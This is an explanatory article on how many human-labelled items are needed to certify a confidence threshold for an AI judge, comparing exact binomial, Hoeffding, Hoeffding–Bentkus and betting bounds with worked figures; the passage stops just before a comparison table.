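# How many human labels are needed to certify a confidence threshold for an AI judge

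## What is being certified, and what do the human labels do?

An AI judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use one when they have more outputs to evaluate than people could read. Usually, the judge receives a question with two answers and picks the better one. Its picks do not always match people's, so some developers let the judge abstain when its confidence is below a threshold and send those items to a human or to a stronger, more expensive model. Certifying a confidence threshold means using human-labelled items to prove, with a small, stated chance of error, that the verdicts above the threshold agree with humans at least as often as the user requires.

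### The selective judge

For each item, the judge produces a verdict and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The simplest score is the probability the model assigns to the answer it prefers. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025), which brought this kind of guarantee to AI judges, instead averages that probability over several prompts, each containing a different set of example human choices. The user then picks a threshold λ. If the score is at least λ, the verdict stands and the item counts as accepted; otherwise the judge abstains. Coverage is the share of all items that are accepted.

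The quantity that matters is the disagreement risk, the true share of accepted verdicts that differ from the human label:

$$R(\lambda) = P(\text{verdict} \neq \text{human label} \mid \text{confidence} \geq \lambda)$$

R(λ) describes the whole population of items, most of which no human will label, so a team can't observe it directly. The team can instead observe the disagreement rate in a calibration set, a random sample of items that humans have labelled. Suppose the team labels 500 items, the judge's confidence reaches λ on 300 of them, and 21 of those 300 verdicts conflict with the human label. Then n(λ), the number of accepted items in the calibration set, is 300, and the observed disagreement rate is 7%. The other 200 labels provide no information about the risk at this threshold. Those items do help estimate coverage, which is about 60% here, but estimating coverage doesn't require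 labels. From here on, label counts include only accepted items unless the text says otherwise.

Human labels are needed because the numerical value of a judge's confidence score is not evidence of how often people agree with the judge. As a baseline, Jung and colleagues set λ to 0.85 to target 85% agreement, using GPT-4 on ChatArena, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The accepted verdicts reached 85% agreement in only 0.1% of 1,000 random splits of the data, because GPT-4's confidence scores badly overstated how often people would agree with it. Confidence scores are still useful for ranking items from safer to riskier.

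The user states the requirement with two numbers. The target risk α is the largest disagreement risk the user will tolerate, so the agreement target is 1 − α. The error level δ is the allowed probability that the calibration procedure certifies a threshold whose risk in fact exceeds α. Writing λ̂ for the threshold that the procedure certifies, the guarantee is

$$P\big(R(\hat{\lambda}) \leq \alpha\big) \geq 1 - \delta,$$

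where the probability is over the random draw of the calibration set. Sometimes no threshold passes, and then the judge has to abstain on everything. A procedure that never certified anything would satisfy the inequality perfectly well, which is why coverage has to enter the accounting alongside α and δ.

### Two layers of probability

The guarantee contains one probability inside another, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose α = 10% and δ = 10%, and 100 teams each draw their own calibration set from the same pool of items and certify a threshold for the same judge.

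On average, at least 90 of these teams will get a threshold whose true disagreement risk is 10% or less. A team whose threshold has a risk of 8%, which is a rate over items, can expect about 80 disagreements in every 1,000 accepted verdicts. The other ten or so teams may have drawn calibration sets on which the judge agreed with the human labels unusually often. One of them might have a threshold with a risk of 12%, and it can expect about 120 disagreements per 1,000 accepted verdicts for as long as it uses that threshold. Its calibration data would not reveal the problem. δ controls the 10% chance of being in this position, which is a rate over calibration sets.

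So it would be wrong to multiply the two figures and conclude that 81% of accepted verdicts are safe. The 90% confidence describes how often the procedure gets it right. It is a little loose to say that a particular certified threshold has a 90% chance of being good, because once the team has its labels, the risk at its threshold is fixed and either exceeds α or does not.

*Trust or Escalate* reports some scatter of this kind. At a 90% agreement target, measured agreement averaged 90.9% over 1,000 random splits of a summarisation dataset, but single splits ranged from 88.6% to 92.4%. Part of that spread comes from the finite test sets on which agreement was measured. A user has only one calibration set, so a good average over splits is little help if theirs is one of the bad ones. A weaker promise, the marginal guarantee, holds only on average over calibration sets. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami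 and Sajjad, 2026) offers one for AI judges.

### Why the threshold needs a margin

Using the labels to lower the threshold until the observed disagreement rate just equals α fails about half the time.

For example, suppose a threshold's true risk is exactly 10% and the calibration set contains 200 accepted items. The number of disagreements among them will average 20 but vary from draw to draw. Under the binomial distribution, which gives the probabilities for a count of independent yes-or-no events, the chance of 20 or fewer is 56%. A threshold with a risk slightly above 10% would therefore look acceptable in more than half of all draws. Even at a risk of 12%, 20 or fewer disagreements would occur about 22% of the time, by a normal approximation.

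If a team tunes the threshold until the observed rate is 10%, the true risk will be above 10% in roughly half of all samples, because sampling error makes the observed rate too low about that often. More labels make the typical overshoot smaller, but the chance of some overshoot stays near one half.

Experiments match the theory fairly closely. When Jung and colleagues tuned GPT-4's threshold to the observed disagreement rate, the accepted verdicts met the agreement target in 47.5%, 54.4% and 56.5% of 1,000 random splits on three datasets. Their own method, which adds a statistical margin, met the target in 90% to 91% of splits with δ set to 10%. The comparison is not exact, because their method also used a cascade of three judges, while the tuned baseline used one.

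To fix this, the team should require an observed disagreement rate some distance below α. With 200 accepted items, α = 10% and δ = 10%, it should certify the threshold only if it finds 14 or fewer disagreements, an observed rate of at most 7%. A threshold with a true risk of 10% would produce 14 or fewer in 9.3% of draws, just below δ, and a worse threshold would do so less often. Allowing 15 disagreements would raise that probability to 14.3%, which exceeds δ.

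Statisticians usually state the same rule using an upper confidence bound, a value, computed from the labels, that exceeds the true risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The team certifies the threshold if this bound is at most α. The bound is just under 10% for 14 disagreements in 200 and above 10% for 15.

The margin here is the three-point gap between 7% and 10%, and more labels shrink it. With 1,000 accepted items, the team could allow about 87 disagreements, again by a normal approximation, so the observed rate could be as high as 8.7%. A smaller margin lets the team certify lower thresholds, so the judge handles more of the items. A team with too few labels can still have a valid guarantee at the same α and δ, but it will probably have to accept lower coverage or find that no threshold passes.

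### What the proof assumes

The binomial calculation relies on the threshold being fixed in advance, as *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) explains. Whether the judge accepts an item then depends only on that item, so each accepted item is independently a disagreement with probability R(λ). If the threshold is chosen after looking at the labels, this no longer holds, so procedures that search over thresholds have to correct for the search or restrict it. Even for a single threshold fixed in advance, the calculation is valid only under some conditions.

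**The calibration items must be a random sample of the items the judge will evaluate.** The judge's training data does not matter. As Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) point out for their own version of the guarantee in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, only the calibration data and the future data have to share a distribution. This condition is easy to break in practice, for example when a team calibrates on answers from today's models and then uses the judge on next month's model. Jung and colleagues tested a version of this, with no evaluated model appearing in both the calibration and test data, and still met their targets in more than 90% of splits. That result is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it, and a larger shift could turn out differently.

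An AI judge's verdicts on ten comparisons built from the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. The ten therefore provide less information than ten independent comparisons, and treating them as independent gives a bound that is too optimistic.

The team must settle the judge's model version, its prompt, any worked examples in the prompt and the formula for the confidence score before using the calibration labels. If someone reads the cases where the judge and the labels disagree and rewrites the prompt to fix them, those labels become development data, and the team needs new ones to certify the threshold.

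These conditions do not require the judge to be good. For a single threshold fixed in advance, they do not require a good confidence score either. A weak judge or an uninformative score reduces coverage, because fewer thresholds will pass, but the guarantee still holds. This matters because confidence scores can be poor in practice. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (Jin, Tao and colleagues, 2026) plotted GPT-4's agreement with humans against its confidence and found that agreement did not always rise with confidence.

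"Agreement" means agreement with whatever label the team collected. For the summarisation data, Jung and colleagues had several annotations per item and used the majority vote. For ChatArena and Auto-J, a benchmark for testing AI judges, they had only one annotation per item, so the guarantee there concerns agreement with one person's vote.

This affects which targets are reachable. They gathered three to five votes per item on a sample of ChatArena items, and among the items their method accepted, the majority answer took 90.2% of the votes on average. Even a perfect predictor of the majority would disagree with a randomly chosen vote on those items about a tenth of the time. So with single-vote labels, a 95% agreement target could be out of reach for reasons that have little to do with the judge, unless the judge is limited to items on which people are nearly unanimous.

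The labels don't have to come from people. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* got its labels by comparing answers with a reference, and in one variant another language model made the comparison. The mathematics is the same, but the guarantee is then about agreement with that procedure, even where the procedure is wrong.

### Where the idea comes from

Both ingredients are much older than AI judges. Statisticians in the 1940s studied tolerance regions, which contain a given share of a population with a given probability over the sample, for instance 90% of future points with probability 99%. That is already the two-layer form. Research on classifiers that may decline to answer was some 60 years old when Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to deep networks. They took a trained image classifier as given, along with a labelled sample, a desired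 risk and an error level, and chose a confidence threshold so that the risk among the accepted images would exceed the desired level with probability below δ. On ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, they could guarantee a 2% error rate with probability 99.9% while still classifying almost 60% of the test images. (An answer counted as correct there if the true label was among the network's top five guesses.)

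In 2021, Bates and colleagues generalised the guarantee from right-or-wrong errors to other kinds of loss, for predictors that output a set of possible answers. Their proof required the risk to move in only one direction as the threshold increased. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) removed that requirement by testing, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α. Certifying a threshold means using the labels to reject that hypothesis. One of the paper's examples is selective classification, where the error rate is computed only over the items that pass the threshold, as it is for a judge.

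In a 2025 paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Jung and colleagues applied this method to AI judges. Their classifier is a language model choosing between two answers, and the correct class is the human preference. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) extends the method to factual correctness and gives a judge with low confidence a second attempt with web search results before it abstains. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends it to choices among five to twenty answers. With that many candidates, confidence is a much poorer guide to agreement with humans, so the method first narrows the field to a shortlist and then tests a confidence threshold for picking the winner. The guarantee for the final pick also assumes that higher confidence makes it more likely that the human favourite is on the shortlist.

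## What is the smallest number of labels that can certify a threshold?

For a 90% agreement target and a 10% error level, the smallest number is 22 accepted items, and the judge has to agree with the human label on all of them. With one disagreement, the minimum rises to 38. Both figures come from the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose a team fixes one threshold λ before looking at any labels. In the calibration set, n items reach the threshold, and the judge's verdict differs from the human label on k of them. The count of disagreements is binomial, as in the earlier example, so at a true risk of R the chance of seeing k or fewer is

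$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \leq k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} R^i (1-R)^{n-i}.$$

To test the threshold, the team supposes that the true risk is exactly α and works out how likely it would then be to see so few disagreements. The threshold passes if

$$P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \leq k) \leq \delta.$$

A riskier threshold would pass even less often, so a bad threshold gets through with probability at most δ, however bad it is.

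The team doesn't control the number of accepted items, n, because it depends on how many sampled items reach λ. Li and colleagues state their version of the bound conditionally on n. For any given n, the number of disagreements among the accepted items follows a binomial distribution, so the error level still holds.

The upper confidence bound that matches this rule is the largest risk still compatible with the data:

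$$\hat{R}^{+} = \sup\{R : P(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \leq k) \geq \delta\}.$$

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *COIN*, a method that filters a language model's answers under the same kind of guarantee, point out that a binary search finds the value quickly, since the probability falls steadily as R rises. There is also a closed form:

$$\hat{R}^{+} = \mathrm{BetaInv}(1-\delta;\ k+1,\ n-k),$$

where BetaInv(p; a, b) is the value below which a Beta(a, b) random variable falls with probability p.

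The Beta distribution comes from treating each label as a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which counts as a disagreement if it is below R. With n such numbers, there are k or fewer disagreements exactly when the (k+1)-th smallest is above R. That number has a Beta(k+1, n−k) distribution, so the binomial probability of k or fewer disagreements equals δ when R is the 1 − δ quantile of this Beta distribution.

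This upper bound can be computed in one line of code. For 4 disagreements among 78 accepted items with δ = 10%, `scipy.stats.beta.ppf(0.9, 5, 74)` in Python or `qbeta(0.9, 5, 74)` in R returns a value just under 10%. The Beta form used by Badshah and colleagues gives the same number as the binomial form used by Jung and colleagues.

One easy mistake is to use the upper end of a standard two-sided interval. A two-sided 90% interval allows 5% for error on each side, so its upper end is a bound with δ = 5%. The result is still valid, but with no disagreements it would take 29 accepted items instead of 22, to give more confidence than the team asked for.

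"Exact" here means that the chance of certifying a bad threshold never exceeds δ. It is usually a little below δ because disagreements come in whole numbers. For example, with 38 accepted items and one disagreement allowed, a threshold whose true risk is 10% passes 9.5% of the time. Bates and colleagues recommend always using this bound when the loss is yes-or-no, as it is for agreement with a human label. Looser bounds, such as Hoeffding's, require more labels to certify the same threshold.

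### With no disagreements

If the judge agrees with the human label on every accepted item, then k = 0 and only one term of the sum remains. The condition becomes

$$(1-\alpha)^n \leq \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \geq \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − α) is negative. For α = δ = 10%, the right-hand side is 21.85, which rounds up to 22.

Minimum number of accepted items, with no disagreements:

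| Agreement target | Target risk α | δ = 10% | δ = 5% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 90% | 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 95% | 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 99% | 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

For small α, ln(1 − α) is close to −α, so the minimum is roughly 3/α accepted items at δ = 5%, or 2.3/α at δ = 10%. Statisticians call the first approximation the rule of three.

No other formula can get below these numbers. Suppose a rule certified a 90% target after 21 agreements out of 21. A threshold with a true risk of 10% produces that sample with probability 0.9²¹, or 10.9%. The probability is almost the same for a threshold with a risk slightly above 10%, so the rule would certify a bad threshold more than 10% of the time. To use fewer labels, a team would have to make another assumption about the judge or accept a weaker guarantee.

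Manufacturers have long used the same arithmetic. *LTPD*, a guide to inspecting product batches, reproduces a sampling table based on two US military specifications. An inspector who wants 90% confidence that at most 10% of a batch is defective has to test 22 parts and find no defects. For limits of 5% and 3%, the inspector has to test 45 and 76 parts. With an AI judge, a disagreement with the human label counts as a defect.

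A team that labels only the minimum number of items will often fail to certify a threshold that meets its target. If the true risk is 5% and the target is 10%, the chance of seeing no disagreements in 22 items is only 32%.

### What each disagreement costs

Most judges will sometimes disagree with people, even on items they judge with high confidence. One disagreement among 22 accepted items raises the upper confidence bound from 9.9% to 16.6% (at δ = 10%), far above the target. The table below gives the smallest sample that passes for each number of disagreements.

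| Disagreements | Accepted items, α = δ = 10% | Observed rate | Accepted items, α = δ = 5% | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 0% | 59 | 0% |
| 1 | 38 | 2.6% | 93 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 52 | 3.8% | 124 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 65 | 4.6% | 153 | 2.0% |
| 4 | 78 | 5.1% | 181 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 91 | 5.5% | 208 | 2.4% |

If the number of accepted items falls between two rows, the row with the smaller number applies. With 45 accepted items and α = δ = 10%, the threshold passes with at most one disagreement.

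Allowing the first disagreement raises the minimum number of accepted items the most. At α = 10% it adds 16 items, the second adds 14, and each of the next three adds 13. At α = 5% the increments fall from 34 to 27. They keep shrinking slowly towards 1/α, which is 10 items at α = 10% and 20 at α = 5%. At a true risk of α, one disagreement turns up every 1/α items on average, so allowing one more takes at least that many extra items, plus a few to keep the error level at δ. Stricter targets make the increments larger. At α = 1% and δ = 5%, allowing one disagreement raises the minimum from 299 to 473.

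The figures for α = δ = 5% also appear in the documentation of OpenTURNS, a software library for uncertainty analysis, as numbers of simulation runs. Engineers may want an output value that exceeds the 95th percentile of all possible outputs with 95% confidence. They can use the largest output from 59 runs, the second largest from 93, or the third largest from 124. The binomial calculation is the same because a run has a 5% chance of landing above the 95th percentile, just as a disagreement has a 5% chance when the true risk is 5%.

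The team should decide how many items to label before it starts and apply the test once, at the end. If it instead follows the table step by step, labeling until there are 22 accepted items and continuing to 38 if one is a disagreement, a bad threshold gets a second chance to pass, which breaks the guarantee. At a true risk of 10%, the threshold passes at the first look 9.8% of the time. Another 4.5% of samples pass at the second look because they have one disagreement in the first 22 items and none in the next 16. The total is 14.3%, well above δ, and a third look at 52 items raises it to 17.3%.

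### From accepted items to total labels

If the team labels a random sample of all items, it also pays for labels on items where the judge abstains. The total is therefore

$$\text{total labels} \approx \frac{\text{accepted items needed}}{\text{coverage}}.$$

At 40% coverage, 78 accepted items need about 195 random labels, and even the minimum of 22 needs about 55. (A team that is only testing one threshold could run the judge first and label nothing but the accepted items.)

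Dividing by coverage gives the right number only on average. A random sample of 195 items at 40% coverage will contain fewer than 78 accepted items nearly half the time. By a normal approximation, the team would need to label about 217 items to have a 90% chance of getting at least 78 accepted ones.

Coverage varies between tasks. At a 90% agreement target, Jung and colleagues reached 55.7% coverage on summaries and 31.8% on ChatArena, where the calibration and test data contained different models. At those rates, getting 78 accepted items would take about 140 labels for summaries and 245 for ChatArena.

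Their setup also needs more labels than the single-judge table suggests. It is a cascade of three judges, each with its own threshold, in which a cheap judge passes low-confidence items to a stronger one. To keep the overall error level at 10%, they test each threshold at δ = 3.3%, a third of that. This raises the minimum from 22 accepted items to 33 for each judge used. With 500 labels and 55.7% coverage, the cascade accepts roughly 279 calibration items, of which the smallest judge, Mistral-7B, handles about 79. A sample of 79 can pass with up to four disagreements at δ = 10%, but with only two at δ = 3.3%.

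A budget of 500 labels with δ = 10% is common in this work, and Jin and colleagues used it too. With that budget, a single judge's threshold must accept at least 22 of the 500 items (4.4%) to certify a 90% target, 9% for a 95% target, and 46% for a 99% target, even if the judge and the human labels agree on every accepted item. So raising the threshold until the judge is almost never wrong doesn't always help, because too few items may reach it to prove that it is safe.

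### Why a stricter target costs more than a lower error level

In the zero-disagreement case, the minimum is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha}.$$

The minimum number of labels depends more on the target risk α than on the error level δ, because it is roughly proportional to 1/α but grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. With δ at 10%, cutting α from 10% to 1% raises the minimum from 22 to 230. With α at 10%, cutting δ from 10% to 1% raises it from 22 to 44. Each halving of δ adds about 0.7/α labels, which is seven when α is 10%.

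When the sample contains disagreements, halving α still increases the required sample size much more than halving δ does. With four disagreements and α = δ = 10%, the sample needs 78 accepted items. Halving δ raises this to 89, while halving α instead raises it to 158.

With a real judge, a stricter target is even harder to meet than this comparison suggests, because the number of disagreements rises above four as more items are labeled. If the threshold's true risk is 5%, 78 accepted items will contain about four disagreements on average, and 158 will contain about eight, which is too many to pass at α = 5%. More labels won't solve this, because the true risk equals the target and leaves no room for a margin. The team has to use a higher threshold with a lower risk, which reduces coverage and leaves fewer accepted items for the test. Lowering δ also requires a wider margin, but more labels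 can make up for that as long as the true risk is below α.

Badshah and colleagues measured both effects on coverage. They calibrated a small open model, Qwen3-8B, as a judge of factual answers, using 1,000 items with automatic correctness labels. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the judge covered 63% of items at α = 10% and δ = 5%. Cutting δ to 1%, a fifth of its former value, reduced coverage to 53%. Merely halving α reduced it to 12%. On HotpotQA, a harder set of questions, they started from 49% coverage at α = 15% and δ = 5%. There the same cut in δ brought coverage down to 37%, while lowering α to 10% left only 4%. (They searched over many pairs of thresholds without correcting for the search, so all of these coverages are probably somewhat generous.)

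With both requirements strict on TriviaQA (α = 5% and δ = 1%), average coverage was 4%, or about 40 items per 1,000. At those settings, a threshold needs at least 90 accepted items in the calibration set to pass. An average of 40 is possible only if no threshold passed in roughly half or more of the 100 random splits, and the judge abstained on every item in those splits.

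## How many more labels do the Hoeffding and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds need?

For a 90% agreement target and a 10% error level, the simple Hoeffding bound needs at least five times as many accepted items as the exact binomial bound. The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound needs 22 items when there are no disagreements, the same as the exact bound, but about 50% more than the exact bound when the observed disagreement rate is 5%.

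If each verdict either agrees or disagrees with the human label, there is no reason to collect the extra labels these two bounds need. The bounds are useful when a verdict can be partly right, because they apply to any loss between 0 and 1. The loss is the penalty for one verdict, from 0 for full agreement with the human label to 1 for full disagreement.

### The simple Hoeffding bound

Write R̂ for the average loss on the n accepted items, which is the observed disagreement rate when labels are yes-or-no. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this average falls a distance x or more below the true risk R:

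$$P(\hat{R} \leq R - x) \leq e^{-2nx^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for x gives the upper confidence bound

$$\hat{R}^{+} = \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The threshold passes if this is at most α, so the team needs

$$n \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(\alpha - \hat{R})^2}.$$

With no disagreements and α = δ = 10%, the right-hand side is 115.1, so the minimum is 116 accepted items. If the observed disagreement rate is 5%, the margin is half as wide, which quadruples the right-hand side to 460.5 and raises the minimum to 461.

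The gap between the exact and Hoeffding bounds widens as the target gets stricter. With no disagreements, the minimum number of accepted items grows roughly with 1/α for the exact bound, but with 1/α² for the simple Hoeffding bound. For a 99% agreement target at δ = 10%, the exact bound needs 230 accepted items and the simple Hoeffding bound needs 11,513.

Bates and colleagues present this version only as an illustration and recommend tighter bounds in practice.

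### The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value

Hoeffding also proved a sharper inequality. For an observed average t below the true risk R,

$$P(\hat{R} \leq t) \leq e^{-n\,h_1(t, R)}, \qquad h_1(t, R) = t \ln\frac{t}{R} + (1-t)\ln\frac{1-t}{1-R}.$$

The function h₁ is the relative entropy between two yes-or-no variables with probabilities t and R. It measures how easily the two can be told apart. It is never smaller than 2(t − R)², so this form is always at least as tight as the simple one. When t = 0, the right-hand side becomes (1 − R)ⁿ, which is exactly the binomial probability of no disagreements, and the minimum number of accepted items falls from 116 to 22. At an observed disagreement rate of 5%, this form needs 138 accepted items.

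The second ingredient comes from Bentkus (2004), in *On Hoeffding's inequalities*, who compared sums of bounded variables with sums of yes-or-no variables. Spreading losses between 0 and 1 cannot make an extreme total much more likely than all-or-nothing losses would. In the form used here,

$$P(\hat{R} \leq t) \leq e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, R) \leq \lceil nt \rceil\big),$$

where e is 2.718… and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The constant e is the price of covering every possible loss between 0 and 1. It is not the best possible constant, and *On the Bernstein-Hoeffding method* (2015) improves on it.

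Angelopoulos and colleagues put the two together as a p-value. A p-value is an upper limit on the chance of seeing results at least this good if the true risk were α, and the team certifies the threshold when it is at most δ:

$$p^{\mathrm{HB}} = \min\Big( e^{-n\,h_1(\min(\hat{R}, \alpha),\, \alpha)},\ \ e \cdot P\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n, \alpha) \leq \lceil n\hat{R} \rceil\big) \Big).$$

h₁ uses the smaller of R̂ and α so that an observed risk above the target gives a p-value term of 1, which can never pass. In the binomial term, nR̂ is the total loss, which for yes-or-no labels is the number of disagreements. For graded losses, the total is rounded up, so 5.2 counts as 6.

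Suppose the judge disagrees with the human label on 6 of 121 accepted items, and α = δ = 10%. The relative-entropy term is 12.8%, which is above δ, so the threshold would fail on that term alone. The binomial probability of 6 or fewer disagreements is 3.6%, and multiplying by e gives 9.8%, so the threshold just passes. The exact bound would use the 3.6% directly. With 6 disagreements in 120 items, the threshold would fail the Hoeffding–Bentkus test.

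At these settings, the relative-entropy term requires fewer labels for zero or one disagreement, the two terms tie at two, and the Bentkus term requires fewer from three on. Using the Bentkus term is the same as running the exact test at δ/e, or 3.7% instead of 10%.

### How the gap grows near the target

The table shows roughly how many accepted items each bound needs at a given observed disagreement rate, with α = δ = 10%. The figures for the exact and Hoeffding–Bentkus bounds in the last row come from a normal approximation with a correction for skew.

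| Observed rate | Exact binomial | Hoeffding–Bentkus | Simple Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 22 | 116 |
| 5% | 80 | 121 | 461 |
| 7% | 200 | 330 | 1,280 |
| 8% | about 410 | about 740 | 2,880 |

The number of items needed for all three bounds rises steeply as the observed rate approaches α, because the remaining margin shrinks. The ratios between these numbers also grow. Simple Hoeffding needs 5.3 times as many items as the exact bound at an observed rate of 0% and about 7 times as many at 8%. By a normal approximation, this ratio levels off at about 7.8 as the observed rate approaches α, and the ratio of Hoeffding–Bentkus to the exact bound levels off at just under 2.

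The factor of 7.8 is the product of two factors of about 2.8. One comes from the variance. A yes-or-no outcome with probability R has variance R(1 − R), which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at R = 50%. The simple Hoeffding bound uses that maximum for every R, but at a risk of 10% the variance is only 0.09. At a 1% target, this factor alone is about 25.

The other factor comes from the shape of the tail. On a normal curve, a result falls at least 1.28 standard deviations below the mean 10% of the time. Hoeffding's exponential bound on that probability doesn't fall to 10% until 2.15 standard deviations. The required sample size grows with the square of this distance. The relative-entropy form removes the variance factor but keeps the exponential tail. Bentkus's inequality instead multiplies the actual binomial tail probability by e, which reduces the distance to 1.79 standard deviations.

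When the number of labels is fixed, a looser bound reduces coverage. With 200 accepted items, the exact bound allows 14 disagreements, Hoeffding–Bentkus allows 12 and simple Hoeffding allows only 4. A team using simple Hoeffding instead of the exact bound would therefore have to raise the threshold until the observed disagreement rate fell from 7% to 2%.

### An experiment that seems to favour Hoeffding

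Wang and colleagues compared the exact and simple Hoeffding bounds in their COIN experiments and reported the opposite ranking on one dataset. They calibrated thresholds for five language models at δ = 5%, using half the data for calibration and half for testing, and averaged the results over 100 trials. The test error was just below the target with the exact bound and further below it with Hoeffding, as expected from a looser bound.

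But on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice benchmark, the Hoeffding bound generally had higher power, meaning that it kept a larger share of the correct answers. For Vicuna-13B at a target risk of 25%, its power was 0.92, which was 0.13 higher than with the exact bound.

*The Price of Choice in Selective Prediction* (2026) notes in a proof that the exact upper bound is never above the simple Hoeffding bound for the same data. Every threshold that passes with Hoeffding therefore also passes with the exact bound, so on any one calibration set the exact bound keeps at least as many correct answers.

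The scoring rule is the likely explanation. Wang and colleagues counted a trial's power as zero if its error rate on the test set exceeded the target. A method that uses most of the allowed risk will exceed the target in some trials, partly because an error rate measured on a finite test set is noisy. For example, a method that keeps 95% of the correct answers in every trial but exceeds the target in one trial out of six scores 0.79. The rule therefore rewards more caution than the guarantee requires. A user who wants that caution can get it more openly by lowering α or δ and keeping the exact bound.

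Wang and colleagues also recommend the Hoeffding bound because it is faster to compute over many thresholds. In practice, this saves very little compared with the cost of a human label.

### When a verdict can be partly right

The exact bound needs a count of disagreements, so it doesn't apply directly if the judge gives scores from 1 to 5 and the loss is the distance from the human score, or if an answer can earn partial credit. It also doesn't apply directly if several people label each item and the loss is the share who disagree with the judge.

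The team can often turn such a loss into a yes-or-no one. Badshah and colleagues did this for factual answers. One of their measures of correctness was token F1, which scores the word overlap between an answer and a reference from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as correct if it scored at least 0.5, so they could use the exact bound. For averaged votes, the team can take the majority. Either choice changes what the guarantee is about. With a majority vote, for example, a judge that agrees with two people out of three has a loss of 0 instead of one third.

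The team can also keep the original average by drawing one of the collected votes at random for each item and using it as the label. The chance that this label disagrees with the judge is exactly the average share of people who disagree with the judge, so the exact bound applies again. The drawback is that the remaining votes are not used.

Hoeffding–Bentkus uses all the votes, but apart from rounding it depends only on their average. Suppose three people label each of 100 accepted items. All three agree with the judge on 88 items, one disagrees on 9 items, and two disagree on the other 3. The total loss is 5, so the average is 5%. The Hoeffding–Bentkus p-value is 15.7%, so the threshold fails at δ = 10%. The p-value would be the same if all three people agreed with the judge on 95 items and disagreed on 5, although the losses with split votes have less than half the variance (0.021 against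 0.048). Lower variance makes the observed average a more reliable estimate of the true risk, so a bound that takes the variance into account can be tighter.

**Empirical Bernstein.** This bound replaces Hoeffding's worst-case variance with the variance σ̂² in the sample:

$$\hat{R}^{+} = \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat{\sigma}^2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

The last term covers the risk that the sample variance underestimates the true variance. It is large in small samples but shrinks quickly as n grows. With fewer than 71 accepted items and δ = 10%, this term alone exceeds a 10% target, even if there are no disagreements. With split votes in the proportions above, the threshold would need roughly 250 items to pass, about twice as many as with Hoeffding–Bentkus.

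*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) develops a bound that treats the labels as rounds of a game. The team starts with a wealth of 1 and, before each label, bets that the loss will be below α. If the loss is L, the team multiplies its wealth by 1 + κ(α − L). The size of the bet, κ, can depend on earlier labels but not on the current one. If the true risk is α or higher, the bets are at best fair, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. So at δ = 10%, the team certifies the threshold if its wealth reaches 10. Because the guarantee covers the whole sequence, the team may check its wealth after every label and stop as soon as it reaches 10, whereas checking after every label with the exact test would break that test's guarantee.

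For the 100 items above, with κ fixed at 0.8 in advance, each full agreement multiplies the wealth by 1.08, each item with one dissenting vote by 0.81, and each item with two dissenting votes by 0.55. The final wealth is about 22, and the threshold passes. With 95 full agreements and 5 full disagreements, each disagreement multiplies the wealth by 0.28, and the final wealth is 2.6. The betting test fails, but the exact test can be used here and passes, with a p-value of 5.8%.

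Simulations by Bates and colleagues show the same pattern. They drew a million samples for each setting, with 100 to 10,000 items per sample. The betting bound was the tightest for every graded loss they tried, and it performed about as well as Hoeffding–Bentkus for yes-or-no losses. They recommend the betting bound for graded losses.

Basu (2026), in *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction*, goes further and claims that the betting bound is provably tighter than the exact binomial bound for bounded losses because its bets adapt to the data. This seems wrong for yes-or-no labels. The labels give no information about the risk beyond the number of disagreements, and standard testing theory shows that the binomial test is the most powerful test based on that number, apart from a small loss because disagreements come in whole numbers. The best constant bet for a given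 number of disagreements gives exactly the relative-entropy bound, which needs 138 items at an observed rate of 5%, compared with 80 for the exact bound.

Basu does identify a real weakness of betting in small samples. The usual rule for choosing bets starts without any knowledge of the loss and, by Basu's estimate, wastes about the first 20 labels learning it. Basu's remedy is to choose the early bets using results from a related task with more data. The guarantee holds even if that task turns out to be a poor match, because the bets still don't depend on labels the team has yet to see. In a test with 134 calibration examples and a 10% target, this gave 18.5% coverage, 5.4 times as much as Hoeffding. (Basu counts errors as a share of all items, including those on which the system abstains, which is an easier target than a limit on the error rate among accepted items.)

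### A comparison on 716 configurations

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) is the largest comparison of these bounds on language-model outputs. It did not involve AI judges, but the set-up is otherwise the same. Kotte used six open models and eight datasets covering named-entity extraction, JSON extraction, factual questions and multiple choice. Each configuration combined a model, a dataset, a confidence score and a target risk of 5%, 10%, 15% or 20%, with δ = 10%.

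The right-hand column below shows how many configurations each bound certified. The middle columns, calculated from Kotte's formulas, show the fewest accepted items that can pass when every loss is 0.

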